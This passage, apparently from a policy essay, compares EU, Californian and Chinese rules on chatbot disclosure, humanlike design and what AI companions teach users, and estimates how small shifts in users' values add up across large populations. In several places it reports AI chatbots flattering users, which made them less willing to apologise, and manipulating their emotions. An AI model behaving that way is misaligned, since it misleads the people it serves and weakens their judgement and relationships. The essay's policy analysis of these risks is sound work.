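Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots, companion robots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much and adjust their trust. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved the text in July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations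 for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted.

The label experiments suggest that telling people a message comes from an AI would do little to stop them from absorbing a machine's values. Most found that an AI label reduced a message's influence slightly or not at all, and people judging faces followed an answer more when they thought it came from an AI. Labels can also weaken beneficial influence. Ballot and colleagues found that people were harder to persuade when they knew they were talking to an AI, which in that study was arguing against conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

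Most chatbot users already know, without a notice, that they are talking to a machine. The Commission still wants companies to show one unless users would almost certainly know anyway, as with a coding assistant sold only to professional developers. It reasons that people who know that chatbots exist can still fail to recognise one. It also warns that people stop noticing a banner they see too often.

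The disclosure duty doesn't cover autocomplete, one of the better-documented ways that machines change opinions. The Commission lists it among the systems that don't interact with people directly, so a program that finishes a user's sentences about the death penalty needs no notice. An employee can also send a customer advice that a chatbot wrote without a notice, as long as the employee has properly reviewed it.

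People may learn more from a notice about whose interests a machine serves than from one saying it is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label had no effect, but showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. The Commission takes a small step toward such notices by asking AI agents, which can make bookings or negotiate contracts, to disclose whom they are acting for. But a tutoring program could truthfully disclose that it acts for a school while teaching pupils that only quick students are good ones. A company may also not know which norms its model conveys.

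There are other reasons to tell people they are talking to a machine. Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister to "Emma from support" may not want to confide in a program, but she can't make that choice unless she knows Emma is one. The Commission mentions personal autonomy and human dignity as well as trust. On this view, companies owe people a notice even if it doesn't change their opinions.

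Disclosure can make bots less effective, though. In the repeated game that Yasseri and colleagues describe, bots lost their advantage at winning cooperation once players knew they were bots. A government that values honesty should accept some loss of cooperation, but it shouldn't assume that disclosure always helps.

California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose this, and they must repeat it and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

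The Commission also thinks that companies will probably need to remind children and users of AI companions repeatedly. None of the experiments described so far tested such reminders. Reminders seem unlikely to do much for adults like the women who built their companions and still saw them as making their own choices. The case for reminding children is stronger, because they trusted a robot less after it told them it was a machine, though they might still have believed what it said about teasing.

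### Making machines less humanlike

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. He worried that many people would believe these machines were conscious and campaign for their rights and welfare, and that some would form unhealthy attachments to them. None of this requires people to learn norms from the machines, so his argument could hold even if humanlike design has no effect on what people think is right.

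Peter, Riemer and West describe both benefits and risks in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025). Karami, Lutz and colleagues summarise those risks in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026). People may misread humanlike behaviour, reveal sensitive information and become dependent on the machine, and companies may manipulate their emotions. The machines may also perpetuate human biases and stereotypes. Plainer design might reduce the first four risks, but a program with no personality can still repeat a stereotype.

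The evidence that plainer design would protect adults' values is weak. A humanlike style had no significant effect on people's judgements about who was at fault in a quarrel, and faces and names had little effect on whether people followed a panel of AI advisers. The main exception is the typing animation that made some women more likely to believe a false claim about women and maths. Users would lose almost nothing if such animations were banned, so even modest evidence might justify a ban. Banning a warm manner would need stronger evidence, because many people want that warmth.

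Humanlike design could also increase a chatbot's influence indirectly, by getting people to talk to it more often. The chatbot could then influence them more over a year without being any more persuasive in a single conversation. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, people engaged more with the most humanlike chatbot, even though they trusted it no more. But the experiment lasted only minutes, so it can't show whether people come back more often.

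The case for humanlike design is strongest in teaching and care. According to Karami and colleagues, the benefits Peter, Riemer and West describe include comfort, motivation and easier access to technology, and people may be more willing to take part and follow instructions. A patient who lives alone might ignore a printed exercise sheet but do the exercises for a machine that asks how her knee is. This argument and the argument for limits both assume that a humanlike manner makes people do more of what a machine suggests. If it makes little difference, plainer design would do little to protect people's values and little harm to teaching. The evidence from teaching is also thin, and the robot that matched its voice to children's voices didn't improve their learning.

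A law would also have to define "humanlike", which is difficult. Karami and colleagues sorted ChatGPT's replies into 17 kinds of humanlike behaviour, including apologising, reasoning and referring to itself. By that standard, "I apologize for the confusion" is humanlike, and so is ChatGPT's explanation that it has no personal name. A chatbot that says "I am a machine" to comply with a disclosure rule would also be behaving in a humanlike way. A government could more easily ban specific features, such as a human photograph or a claim to have feelings.

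China restricts certain relationships between people and AI. Its interim rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other such services to children under 14. They also may not design services to replace real social interaction or induce addiction.

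However, the rules don't treat humanlike design as bad in itself. A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes an article encouraging companies to develop these services for looking after children and keeping older people company. The government seems to want machines that comfort lonely older people without replacing their friends. Companies may find it hard to tell when a service has started to replace friends.

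California nearly adopted a stricter rule for children. According to DLA Piper (2025), the bill AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a ban on children using conversational bots. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Newsom signed further child-protection laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. Shorter sessions would reduce how much children hear from a chatbot, regardless of why it influences them.

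### Governing what machines teach

Rules about content have the best experimental support, because changing what a machine says often changes what people think. Flattery swayed people whether or not the chatbot sounded human, and advice to lie made people more likely to lie whether a person or a program had written it.

China regulates content directly. Its rules forbid companion services from generating content that violates "socialist core values", the government's official list of public values, and require training data to conform to those values. They also forbid companies from pandering to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. This ban addresses a harm close to the one Cheng and colleagues studied, in which a flattering AI made people less willing to apologise. But the rules exclude question-answering, work and education services that don't provide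 continuing emotional interaction. They may therefore not protect someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a quarrel and gets the same flattery. A maths tutor that praises only speed would probably also fall outside the rules.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedding Values and Procedural Defence"), contrasts China's draft rules with the laws of New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a value-neutral tool and let users decide what kind of relationship to have with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. China, in Xin's account, tries to build values into the design. The experiments with biased writing assistants show that a tool doesn't have to be neutral, but they don't settle who should choose its values. A government that can choose them can also use chatbots to discourage dissent.

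A less intrusive option is to make companies publish the values they want their models to have. Some already do, including OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for the chatbot Claude. These documents let outsiders object to a value before millions of people encounter it. But they can't show whether a model behaves as intended, or what its users learn. For example, a company may sincerely write that its model should be honest with people about their mistakes, then train it on ratings from users who prefer to hear that they were right.

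Testing could fill this gap. A company could ask its model thousands of everyday questions, such as whether to lend a brother money again, and see which norms its answers favour. It could then run a trial, randomly giving consenting users one of two versions of the model and asking them about new cases some weeks later. None of the three laws explicitly requires anything like this trial. China makes companies assess their services before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments must cover matters such as training data, emergency procedures and users' ages, but changes in users' values aren't on the list. California's annual reports, which start in July 2027, will cover suicide prevention.

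California also lets people who are injured by a violation of its law sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This may help in the most serious cases, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a chatbot injured them by changing their view of when to apologise.

The table shows which proposals each law adopts. The EU row covers only Article 50(1), since other parts of the AI Act ban some practices outright.

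| Law | Tell people it is a machine | Limit humanlike design | Govern what it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless it is obvious | No | No |
| China, interim rules | Yes, with extra reminders for users who seem dependent | Partly, mainly for minors | Yes, including official values |
| California, SB 243 | If people would be misled, and always for known minors | No | Only self-harm and sexual content |

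Special rules for children make sense, because children gave in to pressure from a group of robots when adults did not, and some talking toys don't object when insulted. But most of the experiments involved children under ten, so the results provide little basis for setting an age limit at 14 or 18. Lawmakers probably chose those ages for other reasons.

### A small shift in many people, or a large one in a few

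A chatbot that barely affects each user could still matter if enough people use it. Suppose half of all adults think it is fine to end a friendship by no longer replying, and that a general-purpose assistant's answers slightly favour this view while a companion chatbot's answers strongly favour it.

| | Assistant | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Share who think it is fine, before and after | 50% to 51% | 50% to 80% |
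| Extra people who think so | 1 million | 30,000 |
| People needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift | About 39,000 | About 40 |

The assistant changes over 30 times as many minds as the companion, but an ordinary psychology experiment would almost certainly miss its effect. A company with 100 million users could detect it easily, which is a good reason to require companies to test for it or give researchers access. The companion's effect is easier to detect and probably matters more to each user's friends.

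The figure of a million extra people depends on several assumptions, including that most of the shifts go in the same direction. If the assistant made half of its users more accepting and the other half less accepting by the same amount, the total wouldn't change. The chatbot in the eight-week persuasion trial argued against each person's view, so its small effects would largely have cancelled out across a divided country.

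Whether shifts cancel out can also depend on what researchers measure. Suppose two sisters quarrel, and the same flattering chatbot tells each of them that she was right. Their opinions about who was to blame move in opposite directions, but both become less willing to apologise. A survey would then show a clear average drop in willingness to apologise but no average change in opinions about blame.

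The shifts must also last. Suppose the assistant adds 1 percentage point every month, but only 40% of the existing shift survives to the next month. This is about how much of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. Just after the twelfth monthly push, the total is

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4¹¹ ≈ 1.7 points,

compared with 12 points if nothing faded. After the first few months, further use maintains the shift but hardly increases it. Norms that people act on every day might fade more slowly than opinions about policy, but there is little evidence either way.

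Finally, other influences must not offset the chatbot's. People also learn how to end a friendship from parents, friends, colleagues and other chatbots. If ten equally popular models each moved their users by 1 point in a direction decided by a coin toss, the shift across all users would typically be about 0.3 points. If all ten had learned from similar text and leaned the same way, the shift would be the full point, so a market with many models protects people only if the models really differ.

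### Choosing, questioning and refusing

People may be less passive than this discussion suggests. They choose which chatbots to use, argue with them and ignore much of what they hear. The boy who told Cayla off for being naughty didn't need legal protection to object. Writers using an AI assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, and some employees objected when an AI agent corrected a colleague's tone.

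This objection is a good one against any calculation that multiplies a laboratory effect by the number of people who own a phone, because participants in a laboratory have to read the advice, while people at home can close the chat. But it is weaker when people don't notice anything to reject. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an excuse for missing a party will check whether the excuse sounds believable, and may never consider whether she owed the host an excuse. The trolley experiment also showed that people are poor judges of their own resistance to advice.

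The objection is also a moral one, because an adult who changes her mind after a chatbot gives her a good reason hasn't been wronged. Many changes would be welcome, such as fewer people thinking it is acceptable to hit children. So a test that detects a shift in values can't by itself show that a company did anything wrong. Regulators would also need to ask whether users could see the reasons, whether the company meant to hide its influence, and whether people had other sources.

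Young children have less choice, since adults usually buy the toy or assign the tutor. China's rules address this by requiring companies to let guardians see a summary of how a child uses a companion service and block particular characters. These controls help if a parent can tell from the summary what a character is teaching. A parent would probably notice a character that swears, but perhaps not one that always agrees with the child about who started a fight.
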